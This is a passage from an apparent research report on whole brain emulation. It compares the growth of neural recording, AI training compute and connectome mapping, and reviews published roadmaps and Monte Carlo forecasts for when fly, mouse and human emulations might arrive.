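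In *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, Gwern proposes applying the same principle to whole people. A network would first learn from as many brains and types of recording as possible, then adapt to one person using scans of the regions that most distinguish that person from others. The better the general model, the less personal data it should need. Gwern does not say how much data either stage would take. The Foresight group that estimated a low-fidelity mouse emulation would cost about $10 million also did not say how much neural data it would need. In The Transmitter's *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity*, computational neuroscientists call for models trained on "trillions of data points". That figure describes the scale of modern AI and is not an estimate of what a brain model requires.

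No one has published an estimate of how many hours of implant recordings would be enough to copy a particular person. Mineault and colleagues expect personalised models, and models that keep learning, to need more data than the visual twins, and say the amount is difficult to forecast. Results from the twins suggest that if the general model is good, only a small share of the data might have to come from the person being copied. But predicting a neuron's response to a picture is much easier than predicting what someone will decide or remember, so we can't apply the figure of a few hours to a whole person.

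### Adjusting a conventional model

The least demanding proposals keep the conventional model and use brain data to correct it. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes two ways to do this for language models. Developers already improve these models by having people rate their answers. The first method would also scan each rater's brain and, in training, reward answers that produced a favourable signal in regions involved in judging value. In the second, signals from people solving problems would indicate when the model should reconsider a line of reasoning and try another. A separate network would learn to predict the brain signals, so developers would not have to scan someone for every answer.

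The paper doesn't specify how much data would be enough. It says existing results are too limited to establish how performance would scale, and suggests using public datasets before collecting new ones.

Experiments that used brain recordings to improve image classifiers have had small datasets. Mineault and colleagues list four, with recordings from 102 to 8,000 neurons. All four reported that brain data made the classifiers more accurate on distorted or deliberately misleading images, but most compared their results with ordinary networks rather than networks already trained to resist such images. Mineault and colleagues ran their own simulations with an artificial network in place of the brain. When they added its internal activity to the standard training for resisting such images, accuracy improved by at most about one percentage point, which they say doubling the computing power could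 also achieve.

*How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* (Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow, 2026) is a theoretical analysis of when brain data should help. In the analysis, a model first learns which features of an input the brain responds to, then learns a task from labelled examples while being discouraged from using other features. The brain data helps mainly by identifying features the model can ignore.

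They express its value as an exchange rate, the number of extra labels that would improve the model as much as one brain sample. The rate is highest when the labels are noisy, the recordings are clean, and the brain uses a small set of features that are also the right ones for the task. It falls as more brain data is added, because the brain's features never match the task perfectly. With plenty of labels, even unlimited brain data is worth no more than a fixed number of additional ones:

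maximum value in labels = σ²(d − k)² / (d × m²)

Here d is the number of input dimensions, k is the number of dimensions the recorded brain activity responds to, σ² is the label noise, and m measures how much of the task depends on features missing from the recordings. Halving m makes the brain data worth up to four times as much. For the paper's simplified fMRI experiment, with 4,096 input dimensions, 410 brain dimensions and m = 0.05, the maximum is about 20 million labels. At the paper's rate of one label every two seconds, people could produce those in about 11,000 hours.

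In that example, developers should collect no brain data if a brain sample costs at least 20 times as much as a label. Even below that price, they should collect only a limited amount, and the percentage they save shrinks towards zero as the supply of ordinary data grows. This is discouraging for language models, which have trillions of words to learn from, but brain data looks more promising for skills with few or unreliable examples.

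The calculation assumes a linear-Gaussian model, in which brain activity and correct answers are weighted sums of the inputs plus bell-curve noise. Real brains and language models are highly nonlinear, so the formula is a better guide to which factors matter than to the actual savings. The calculation also treats brain data as an aid to some other task. In a low-fidelity emulation, reproducing the brain's activity is part of the task, so a limit on how many labels brain data can replace does not limit the data's value.

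### From targets to dates

The table converts these targets into doublings, counting from the year given for each starting level. The fast and slow doubling times are 2.6 and 4.3 years for samples per second, and 3.6 and 7.4 years for neurons recorded with electrodes. No one has established a growth rate for total hours, so the fast column uses the recent seven-and-a-half-month doubling time of Neuralink's collection and the slow column uses 2.6 years. The starting level for EEG is the roughly 100,000 hours of neural data of all kinds that Mineault and colleagues found in open archives, so it overstates the amount of scalp EEG.

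| Target | Amount needed | Starting level | Doublings | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every human neuron | 17 trillion samples a second | 20 million (2025) | 19.7 | 2075 | 2110 |
| Every mouse neuron | 14 billion samples a second | 20 million (2025) | 9.5 | 2049 | 2066 |
| Human sample plus wiring map, low estimate | 12 million neurons | 340 per implant (2026) | 15.1 | 2081 | 2138 |
| Mouse sample plus wiring map, high estimate | 1 million neurons | 5,000 (2025) | 7.6 | 2053 | 2082 |
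| Mouse sample plus wiring map, low estimate | 10,000 neurons | 5,000 (2025) | 1 | 2029 | 2032 |
| Scalp EEG model, as published | 84 million hours | 100,000 (2024) | 9.7 | 2030 | 2049 |
| Scalp EEG model, corrected | 11 million hours | 100,000 (2024) | 6.8 | 2028 | 2042 |
| Twin of one visual area | 3–26 hours | Already reached | 0 | Now | Now |
| Copy of one person from implants | No estimate | | | | |
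| Language model adjusted with brain data | No estimate | | | | |

At either rate, recordings would reach only the smaller targets within the next ten years. The low estimate for a mouse is one doubling away, and imaging has already reached the high estimate if the model doesn't need precise spike times. The model would then still lack a wiring map, since no one has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. The human sample is much further off, partly because implants in people record far fewer neurons than experiments in animals do.

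The EEG dates depend more on money than on technology, because the sensors already exist. A funder willing to pay 10,000 volunteers could collect 11 million hours in under two years, regardless of the past trend. Someone could therefore test the cheapest version of low-fidelity emulation well before 2036, but its data target has the weakest evidence of all the targets.

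## How fast machine learning compute has grown, and what the comparison shows

Computing power for conventional AI has grown much faster than the number of neurons that neuroscientists record. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows that training compute for frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The best estimate for neurons recorded with electrodes is one doubling every 5.2 years, so training compute has been doubling twelve times as often.

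### Estimating training compute

Developers often keep a model's training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it from details such as these:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × share of peak speed achieved

Epoch AI plots these totals against release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, much as Stevenson and Kording did for neurons. For 428 notable models released since 2010, the line rises by a factor of 4.7 a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2.

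The measured growth rate depends somewhat on which models are counted. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI counted only models that ranked among the ten largest when they were released. Their training compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010, but growth slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. The later rate excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used so much compute for their time that including them lowers it to 3.3-fold. Training compute for language models as a group grew faster, at 9.5-fold a year from 2017, because they started small and were catching up with the largest systems of other kinds. For the largest language models, Epoch AI estimates growth of about fivefold a year since mid-2020, with a 90% interval of four to six.

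Individual models roughly fit the trend. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. That is a 1,600-fold increase in just over five years, or 4.2-fold a year. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, used about a billionth as much compute as Grok 4, so training compute doubled 30 times in under 13 years. Electrode recordings, which double every 5.2 years, doubled two or three times in that period.

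### Money, chips and time

Most of this growth came from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5-fold a year, while computing per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Their product is 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth, and the increase in computing per dollar accounts for the rest.

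Another Epoch AI analysis splits the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors. The number of chips in a training run rose 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. More chips therefore account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter. The three rates multiply to 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold growth in training compute, because some models lack data on one or more of the factors.

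### Training data and algorithms

Language models also learn from more text each year. Epoch AI estimates that training datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, doubling every 6.4 months. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens in 2023 and Llama 4 on about 30 trillion in 2025.

Developers can't sustain this growth on existing human-written text. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 400 trillion tokens, and its median estimate is that developers will have used all of it by 2028. Training a model on that much text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 100 times as much as Grok 4. At fivefold growth a year, training compute would reach that level in mid-2028, 2.9 years after Grok 4, so the estimate still looks reasonable.

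Better algorithms and cleaner data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI found that this compute halved about every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a similar gain, about threefold a year, from the falling price of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. That estimate measures the efficiency of running a model, which may not improve at the same rate as the efficiency of training one.

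An Epoch AI newsletter gives a higher best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. This includes improvements in post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned from large amounts of text. The published estimates it reviews range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, partly because few models have reliable figures for both compute and ability.

Growth in efficiency depends partly on growth in training compute, because some algorithms help more at larger scales. We therefore can't multiply fivefold yearly growth in compute by threefold growth in efficiency and count the result as a 15-fold increase in compute. In one experiment the newsletter describes, switching from an older network design to the modern transformer used in today's language models cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If much of the measured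 progress depends on scale in this way, efficiency will improve more slowly when compute growth slows.

### What could slow the growth

Spending can't rise 3.5-fold a year for long. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Two more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's spending from about $40 billion to $640 billion a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth would therefore depend more on borrowing, savings or new investors.

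Chip production is growing more slowly than training compute. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Leading developers can outpace this for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from 25% to 100% in about three years. Epoch AI expects that the top companies' growth would then depend more directly on chip production. It says that speeding up chip production would require dramatic economic changes, because AI investment is already close to $1 trillion a year. Developers also need chips to serve their users, whose demand appears to be growing much faster than compute supply.

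Longer training runs will soon stop contributing much to growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer can often do better by starting later with faster chips and improved methods, and that frontier training runs will reach this length around 2027. Run length has recently grown about 1.4-fold a year. If it stopped growing and nothing else made up the difference, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once.

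That would require more electricity and larger buildings. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State. The largest data centres each need close to a gigawatt and take about two years to build, so developers have to plan their power supply well before a training run. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This is a little slower than the growth in training compute.

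Compute growth may already have slowed. According to the newsletter on efficiency, AI capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. *Trends in AI* nevertheless projects that the main trends will continue through 2030.

### The growth rates side by side

The table gives the preferred estimate for each measure. The last column shows how much training compute grows, at fivefold a year, while the measure in that row doubles once.

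| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth in training compute over one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded with electrodes | 1.14-fold | 5.2 years | About 4,000-fold |
| Neurons recorded by imaging | 1.54-fold | 1.6 years | 13-fold |
| Information rate of neural recordings | 1.31-fold | 2.6 years | 66-fold |
| Training compute | 5-fold | 5.2 months | 2-fold |
| Training data for language models | 3.7-fold | 6.4 months | 2-fold |

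The figure for electrodes is very sensitive to the growth rates. If training compute grows between fourfold and sixfold a year, it increases by a factor of between 1,400 and 11,000 in the 5.2 years it takes the number of neurons recorded to double. With Stevenson and Kording's older doubling time of 7.4 years, fivefold annual growth gives a factor of about 150,000. If compute growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which chip sales are growing, compute would still increase more than 100-fold in 5.2 years.

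### Why the ratio does not give a date

Which technology arrives first depends on how far each has to go as well as how fast it grows, so these ratios alone cannot predict the order. If, to take an invented example, transformative AI required a million times Grok 4's training compute, reaching it would take 20 doublings, or almost nine years at the current rate. Electrode recordings need only one doubling to reach 10,000 neurons, the low estimate for a mouse sample, so they would get there in about five years despite growing far more slowly. A complete human recording also needs about 20 doublings, but the information rate doubles only every 2.6 years, so it would take about 50 years.

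We can do this calculation for neural recordings because a brain has a known number of neurons. No one knows how much training compute transformative AI requires, and better algorithms keep lowering the requirement. Compute is also only an input to AI capability. The first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' results on many tests, has risen by a steady 14 points a year, while models without this training improved by 6 points a year. The faster progress came from a new way of using compute, so extrapolating training compute alone would not have predicted it.

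The ratios also compare different kinds of quantity. Training compute accumulates over a run, whereas a neuron count is the number of neurons recorded at once. The closest neural equivalent to training compute is the total number of neuron-hours in a dataset, which has no established trend. Neuralink's collection has recently grown almost as fast as training data for language models, but from a tiny base.

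Most of the growth in training compute came from companies spending more. If we leave out spending, the gap between compute and neural recording is much smaller. The computing a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years, while the number of neurons recorded by imaging doubles every 1.6 years. This comparison is rough because the neuron count is not measured per dollar, but it suggests that microscopes have improved about as quickly as AI chips. Electrodes have improved more slowly than either.

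Language model developers could increase their datasets 3.7-fold a year by collecting more of the text that people had already put on the internet for other reasons. Neuroscientists have no similar store to collect from, because brain activity is lost unless someone records it as it happens.

Someone has to arrange and pay for almost every hour of neural recording. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that calcium imaging costs roughly $20 to $100 an hour, using a microscope that typically costs more than $500,000. Functional MRI costs about $1,000 an hour. Brain implants are a partial exception because they can record during everyday use, but each new participant needs an operation.

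As public text runs out, AI developers will also have to create more of their training data. They already spend billions of dollars on this and use existing models to write synthetic text for training new ones. A brain model could generate synthetic recordings too, but those would only repeat what the model had already learned, including its mistakes, so finding out what an unrecorded neuron does would still require an experiment.

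### The computing an emulation would need

More computing power would not help emulation much at present, because leading AI companies probably have enough to run a simplified human-scale model. In the Asimov Press essay, Schons estimates that such a model would need about 10 exaFLOP/s (10 billion billion operations a second) and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The memory estimate agrees with Zanichelli and colleagues' figure of 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, or 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes for the human brain's 86 billion neurons.

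The processing estimate is less certain. For a mouse, Schons gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s, while the full report gives about 0.1 petaFLOP/s. If a human brain needed as much processing power per neuron as the report estimates for a mouse, it would need 0.12 exaFLOP/s. Both estimates leave out much of the biology. The report's models omit long-term changes in synapses, and a faithful emulation might need far more detail in each neuron. Estimates in the 2008 roadmap ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on how much detail matters.

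Hardware that can perform even 10 exaFLOP/s already exists. An early version of xAI's Colossus data centre had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and could theoretically perform more than 100 exaFLOP/s. The largest known AI data centre now has the capacity of 1.5 million such chips, about 150 times what Schons's estimate requires. The supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough to hold one such model.

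These figures assume that the chips spend all their time calculating, which they don't. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. Simulating about five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours, which is 120 times slower than real time. The model had only 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real brain, and the team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells.

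The simulation ran slowly mainly because the chips had to wait for signals from one another. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes a platform for simulating a whole human brain, concludes that memory and communication limit such models more than calculation does. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while memory speed has risen only 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips only 1.4-fold. At those rates, processing speed doubles every 1.3 years, memory speed about every three years and connection speed about every four. Growth in training compute therefore overstates how quickly computers are getting better at running emulations.

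Better software could reduce the problem. Most simulations update every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times per simulated second, even when they are inactive. Event-driven programs update a synapse only when a spike arrives, which could cut processing by a factor of 100 or more. The benefit is smaller when many neurons fire often, and detailed neuron models are harder to run this way.

The worm *C. elegans* is the clearest evidence that computing isn't the main obstacle. A single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, nearly seven times as many as the worm has, yet no one has built an accurate emulation of it. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that models trained only on worm recordings would need almost ten times as much data as now exists to predict the worm's neural activity well. They describe brain models as "severely data-constrained". Faster computers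 allow more detailed models, but more detailed models have more unknown values to set. At 10,000 values per neuron, a model of the human brain would have nearly a quadrillion, about 1,000 times as many as the largest AI models of late 2025.

Fitting those values to data would also take compute. Zanichelli and colleagues do not estimate how much, because it varies too widely between models. Extra compute could matter more for fitting than for running the finished model, especially for a low-fidelity emulation. Enough compute already exists for at least one such proposal, the plan to train a model on scalp EEG. That plan uses Llama-70b as a guide, and Epoch AI estimates that training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/600 of what Grok 4 used. But the plan also requires millions of hours of EEG, which no one has recorded.

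## Roadmaps that date whole brain emulation

Most people who have tried to date whole brain emulation listed the technologies it would need, estimated when each would be ready and took the latest date, rather than extrapolating the number of recorded neurons. Recordings from living brains play only a small part in most of these forecasts, because the forecasters expected to get most of their data by slicing and scanning a dead brain. Their central dates for a human emulation mostly fall between the late 2040s and the 2060s, whereas extrapolating the trend in information rate gives a complete human recording only around 2075.

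### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap divides whole brain emulation into three steps. Researchers would scan a preserved brain in enough detail to see its synapses, turn the images into a software model, and run the model on a computer with a simulated body and surroundings. They would not need to know how a brain produces thought, because modelling its components and their interactions correctly should produce the right behaviour.

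Whole brain emulation works only if its builders can ignore everything below some level of detail, a condition that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Computers satisfy it, since a program can reproduce a chip's logic operations without tracking the electric currents inside it. No one knows whether brains satisfy it, or at what level. Their roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from large brain modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll, most workshop participants expected an emulation to need a level between a network of simple spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemicals inside each part of a cell. They thought this would require images with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.

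The roadmap gives dates only for computing. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how many operations per second it would take to emulate a human brain at each level of detail, then extended past trends in the price of computing.

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Date on the ordinary computer trend | Date on the supercomputer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
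| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology (currents and ion channels in each part of a cell) | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| Proteins and gene expression as well | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

The computing a dollar buys grows tenfold every 6.4 years on the ordinary computer trend and every 3.7 years on the supercomputer trend. The roadmap presents both columns as dates for a $1 million computer, but the supercomputer dates are calculated from Roadrunner, a 2008 machine that cost about $100 million. For a $1 million machine on that trend, the roadmap's formula gives dates about seven years later, such as 2041 for electrophysiology.

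Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if an electrophysiological level of detail is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades sooner. The slower trend does not overturn this, since $1 billion would still buy enough computing for a human brain by about 2049.

Prices have recently stayed closer to the slower trend. Epoch AI estimates that computing per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which implies a tenfold rise every 5.8 years. But AI companies now spend far more than the roadmap's budgets. The largest AI data centre can in theory perform about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations a second, which is over 1,000 times the estimate for spiking neurons and about a seventh of the estimate for electrophysiology.

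### Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to date the scanning and the neuroscience as well. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random, works out the result, and repeats the process many times to see how often each outcome occurs. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios, each with these steps:

1. Draw the level of detail an emulation needs from a bell curve centred on detailed electrophysiology. The 2008 estimates then give the computing required.
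2. Draw a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Fit a curve to a random resample of historical computing prices, and find the year when the budget buys enough computing.
4. Draw the year when serious research on brain-scale scanning begins, within 30 years of the forecast.
5. Add the time needed to develop scanning, from a bell curve centred on 10 years with a standard deviation of 10.
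6. Separately, add to the same starting year the time needed to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. This has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
7. Take the latest of the computing, scanning and neuroscience dates.

As an invented example, suppose that research begins in 2030, scanning takes 12 years, the neuroscience takes 28, and computers become powerful enough in 2049. Emulation then arrives in 2058, when the neuroscience is ready, and faster scanning would not bring it forward.

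The best-known results, with a median of 2059, come from early versions of the paper, which used price data from the economist William Nordhaus. The current version uses a dataset by Koh and Magee and gives somewhat later dates. An appendix tests a different curve.

| Computing prices | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | Before 2040 | Runs in which computing never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus data, levelling off | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 10% | 51% |
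| Koh and Magee data, levelling off | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 2.4% | 20% |
| Exponential growth without a limit | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | | None |

The dates and percentages are based only on the runs in which emulation arrives. In the early version, computers never became powerful enough in 51% of runs. Including those runs lowers the chance of emulation by 2059 from 50% to about 25%, and the chance before 2040 from 10% to about 5%. Sandberg also assumed that emulation is possible in principle, so any doubt about that lowers the figures further.

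Computing is the last technology to arrive in 56% of the current version's successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With the older price data, neuroscience most often arrives last, at 51%. If computing arrives last, people should get plenty of warning, because emulations of smaller animals will already work. A breakthrough in neuroscience could come suddenly, after decades of apparent failure, when computers are already powerful enough to run many copies of the first emulation.

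The growth of AI data centres makes these neuroscience-limited runs more relevant than they seemed in 2014, but they depend on the part of the model with the least evidence. Sandberg had no comparable project from which to estimate how long the neuroscience would take, and he describes the whole result as little more than a combination of his own guesses. The model also has no separate term for recording living brains, so faster or slower growth in neural recording could affect its dates only by changing the guess about neuroscience.

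### Hanson's objection to the cost floor

The economist Robin Hanson welcomed the model but objected to its S-shaped curve for computing prices, which approaches a floor by about 2040 in the version he read. The model also caps project budgets at $1 billion, so in many runs no one can ever afford an emulation.

Hanson accepted that progress in computing might slow, but found it implausible that artificial computing would permanently stop getting cheaper while still costing far more than a biological brain. Brains evolved and seem far from the best possible design. A budget that never grows also implies that the economy stops growing.

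Sandberg's exponential version removes the floor, so every run eventually has enough computing power. The median date moves later, to 2115, because a single exponential fitted to the whole price history follows the slow long-term average and misses the faster progress after 2000. Hanson's objection is therefore a good reason to reject the runs in which emulation never arrives, but it doesn't show that emulation will come sooner.

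The 2115 date is probably too late, at least if electrophysiology is detailed enough. Prices have recently improved slightly faster than the 2008 roadmap's slower trend, which reaches that level of detail by 2049 with a $1 billion budget.

### Probes and overlooked bottlenecks

In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014), Eth, Foust and Whale asked whether emulation was plausible by 2063. They identified four essential technologies: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and environment.

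They were most uncertain about whether engineers would develop tiny probes that could gather large amounts of neural data inside a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation would become cooperative or competitive. They built four scenarios from these two uncertainties, and judged it most likely that people would achieve emulation and use it for moderately cooperative ends.

Of the older forecasts, this one depends most directly on neural recording, and engineers have not yet built such probes at the necessary scale.

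Alstott (2014) warned in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that most forecasts consider only some of the technologies emulation needs, so a technology that nobody has examined could develop slowly and delay the whole project. The 2008 dates are open to this criticism because they cover only computing. Sandberg's model includes more of the project, but it represents years of work on cell types, synapses and learning with a single random number.

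### Schons's dates for a fly, a mouse and a person

In a 2026 essay for Asimov Press, Maximilian Schons estimates that researchers could build an accurate, well-validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years. If they succeed, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s.

| Brain | Optimistic date | Optimistic cost | Date with Schons's error bars | Cost with Schons's error bars |
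|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | 2029–2034 | About $100 million | | |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Up to ten years later | About $10 billion |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2060s to late 2090s | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

Schons's error bars extend only toward later dates and higher costs, so the late 2040s is an early estimate rather than his central forecast. It is also earlier than 2053, the year by which emulation has arrived in a quarter of the successful runs of the current version of Sandberg's model.

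The estimates come from dozens of conversations with experts and from guesses informed by technological trends. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, also estimated that fish and fly emulations would take three to eight years and a human one "a few decades". This is not independent support, because Anton Arkhipov of the institute co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation with Schons and others.

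Schons's date for human emulation applies to a generic brain, without any particular person's memories and personality. The 2008 roadmap treats generic and individual emulation as separate levels of success. A generic emulation learns and behaves like a typical member of the species, while an individual emulation resembles one brain more than any other. Only an individual emulation would help people who hope to copy a few trusted experts, and Schons gives no date for one.

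*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* interprets the estimate even more narrowly, as the date of a "frozen" brain whose connections never change. Schons's essay doesn't support this reading, since he lists activity-driven changes in wiring among the features any viable emulation must have. The memo is right that most existing models leave such changes out, but builders will have to model them if the first human emulation has to learn as people do.

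### The falling cost of a wiring map

In 2023, Schons thought brain emulation was absurd. He changed his mind largely because mapping a brain's wiring was becoming much cheaper. To make such a map, called a connectome, researchers traditionally cut a preserved brain into very thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then proofread the traces, because the software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together. The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron.

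This 165-fold fall took about four decades, so the cost halved roughly every 5.3 years. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the cost would have to fall another 10,000-fold, to about $0.01 per neuron. At the historical rate, that would take about 70 years.

Mapping a mouse brain for $1 billion would mean spending about $10 per neuron. Mouse neurons are much larger and more branched than fly neurons, and Asimov Press estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per mouse neuron. At the historical rate of cost decline, closing that gap would take 35 years. Schons's dates therefore depend on new methods cutting costs much faster than before.

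PATHFINDER, a tracing program that Google Research released in 2025, is the method that most clearly reduces human work. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, teaching it to recognise normal branching and proportions. When the program considers joining two fragments, the network scores how much the result looks like a real neuron. Schons says this reduces human proofreading about 80-fold.

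In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it $7–21 billion. An 80-fold saving on proofreading would cut that bill to about $90–260 million and the total to roughly $290–560 million. If proofreading costs $1,000 per neuron before the saving, however, it would still cost about $875 million afterwards.

Two other techniques could help. In expansion microscopy, researchers infuse brain tissue with a polymer that swells and enlarges the tissue up to about twenty times. They can then see synapses with an ordinary light microscope and use dyes to show which proteins the synapses contain. In the second technique, the non-profit E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which appear as different colours under the microscope. Software can then follow a neuron by its colour, even where its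 branches are tangled with those of other neurons.

Finished fly maps do not yet show large savings in labour. Mineault (2026) says in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that proofreaders spent 33 person-years on the first version of FlyWire, the 2024 map of a female fly's brain. A male fly map followed in September 2026, after ten years of work that included 44 person-years of proofreading, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026). The female map has 139,255 neurons and the male map has 166,700, so proofreaders completed about 4,200 neurons per person-year on the first and 3,800 on the second. Much of the work on the male map was probably done before PATHFINDER was available, so the next large maps will be a better test of whether it saves labour.

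Mapping a human brain would take far more work. Experts spent 3.5 hours per neuron proofreading a small piece of human cortex, and the memo estimates that a whole brain would take 300 billion hours at that rate. Even an 80-fold reduction would leave almost 4 billion hours, or a year's work for nearly 2 million people, so proofreading would have to become almost fully automatic.

The memo estimates that today's electron microscopes would need about 190,000 machine-years to image a human brain, at a cost of around $100 billion. Expansion microscopy might reduce this to 16,000 machine-years and $4 billion. That estimate assumes microscopes as fast as one existing system and as detailed as another, much slower one.

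Scaling up from a mouse at current equipment prices, Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, but he expects the whole human emulation to cost only tens of billions. His late-2040s estimate must therefore assume that mapping becomes several times cheaper than that.

### Inferring activity from wiring

A connectome counts the synapses between each pair of neurons, but Mineault explains that it leaves out how strong each synapse is, how long its signals take and how easily each cell fires. Because complete recordings of mammalian brains are likely to stay out of reach, Schons, Zanichelli and colleagues want to infer these values from the structure and chemistry of dead tissue.

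Researchers would start with small animals, recording as much activity as possible in a living worm, fish or fly, then mapping the wiring and important molecules in the same animal's brain. With enough paired recordings and maps, they could train a model to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and proteins. If the model's predictions were also accurate for animals outside its training data, researchers could apply the model to a mouse or human brain that no one had fully recorded.

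The best evidence that this might work is a 2024 model of the whole fly brain, which researchers at UC Berkeley built from its connectome without fitting each neuron to recordings. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses, with one overall constant that they set by trial and error. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar in the model, this triggered the neurons for feeding. The activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well.

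This success was narrow. Asimov Press notes that most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, and that the model did not fly, learn or socialise. Flies are also an unusually favourable case because their wiring varies little between individuals and determines much of what their circuits do. Mineault points out that far more depends on learning in the mammalian cortex, so a method that works for a fly's taste circuit could fail for a mouse's memory of where it found food.

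Inferring function from structure is "an unsolved challenge" according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and speculative according to Schons. Recording more neurons would not necessarily solve it, because many different sets of parameter values can produce the same activity. Zanichelli's team therefore also wants experiments that switch individual neurons on or off and measure how the rest of the network responds.

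The date of a human emulation depends heavily on whether this approach works. If it does, researchers need only enough recordings to learn the general rules, and they could do much of that work in animals small enough to record almost completely. Scanning and modelling would then be the main remaining obstacles to a human emulation. If the approach fails, builders will need far more activity data from human brains, and the much later dates implied by the recording trends apply again.

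### What researchers have built by 2026

The 2008 roadmap found no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately. Its milestones were, in order, a simple animal such as the worm *C. elegans*, an invertebrate that could learn, a mouse or rat, a larger mammal and a human. It identified the most likely constraints as computing power and the money for large scanning facilities.

Eighteen years after Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap, the most advanced worm model reproduces basic movement with fixed connections but cannot learn. Computing power has grown as they hoped, but the shortage of biological data has proved more serious than they expected.

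Mapping has progressed much further. The male fly connectome is the largest brain map so far, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can follow signals from the senses through the brain to the neurons that control muscles.

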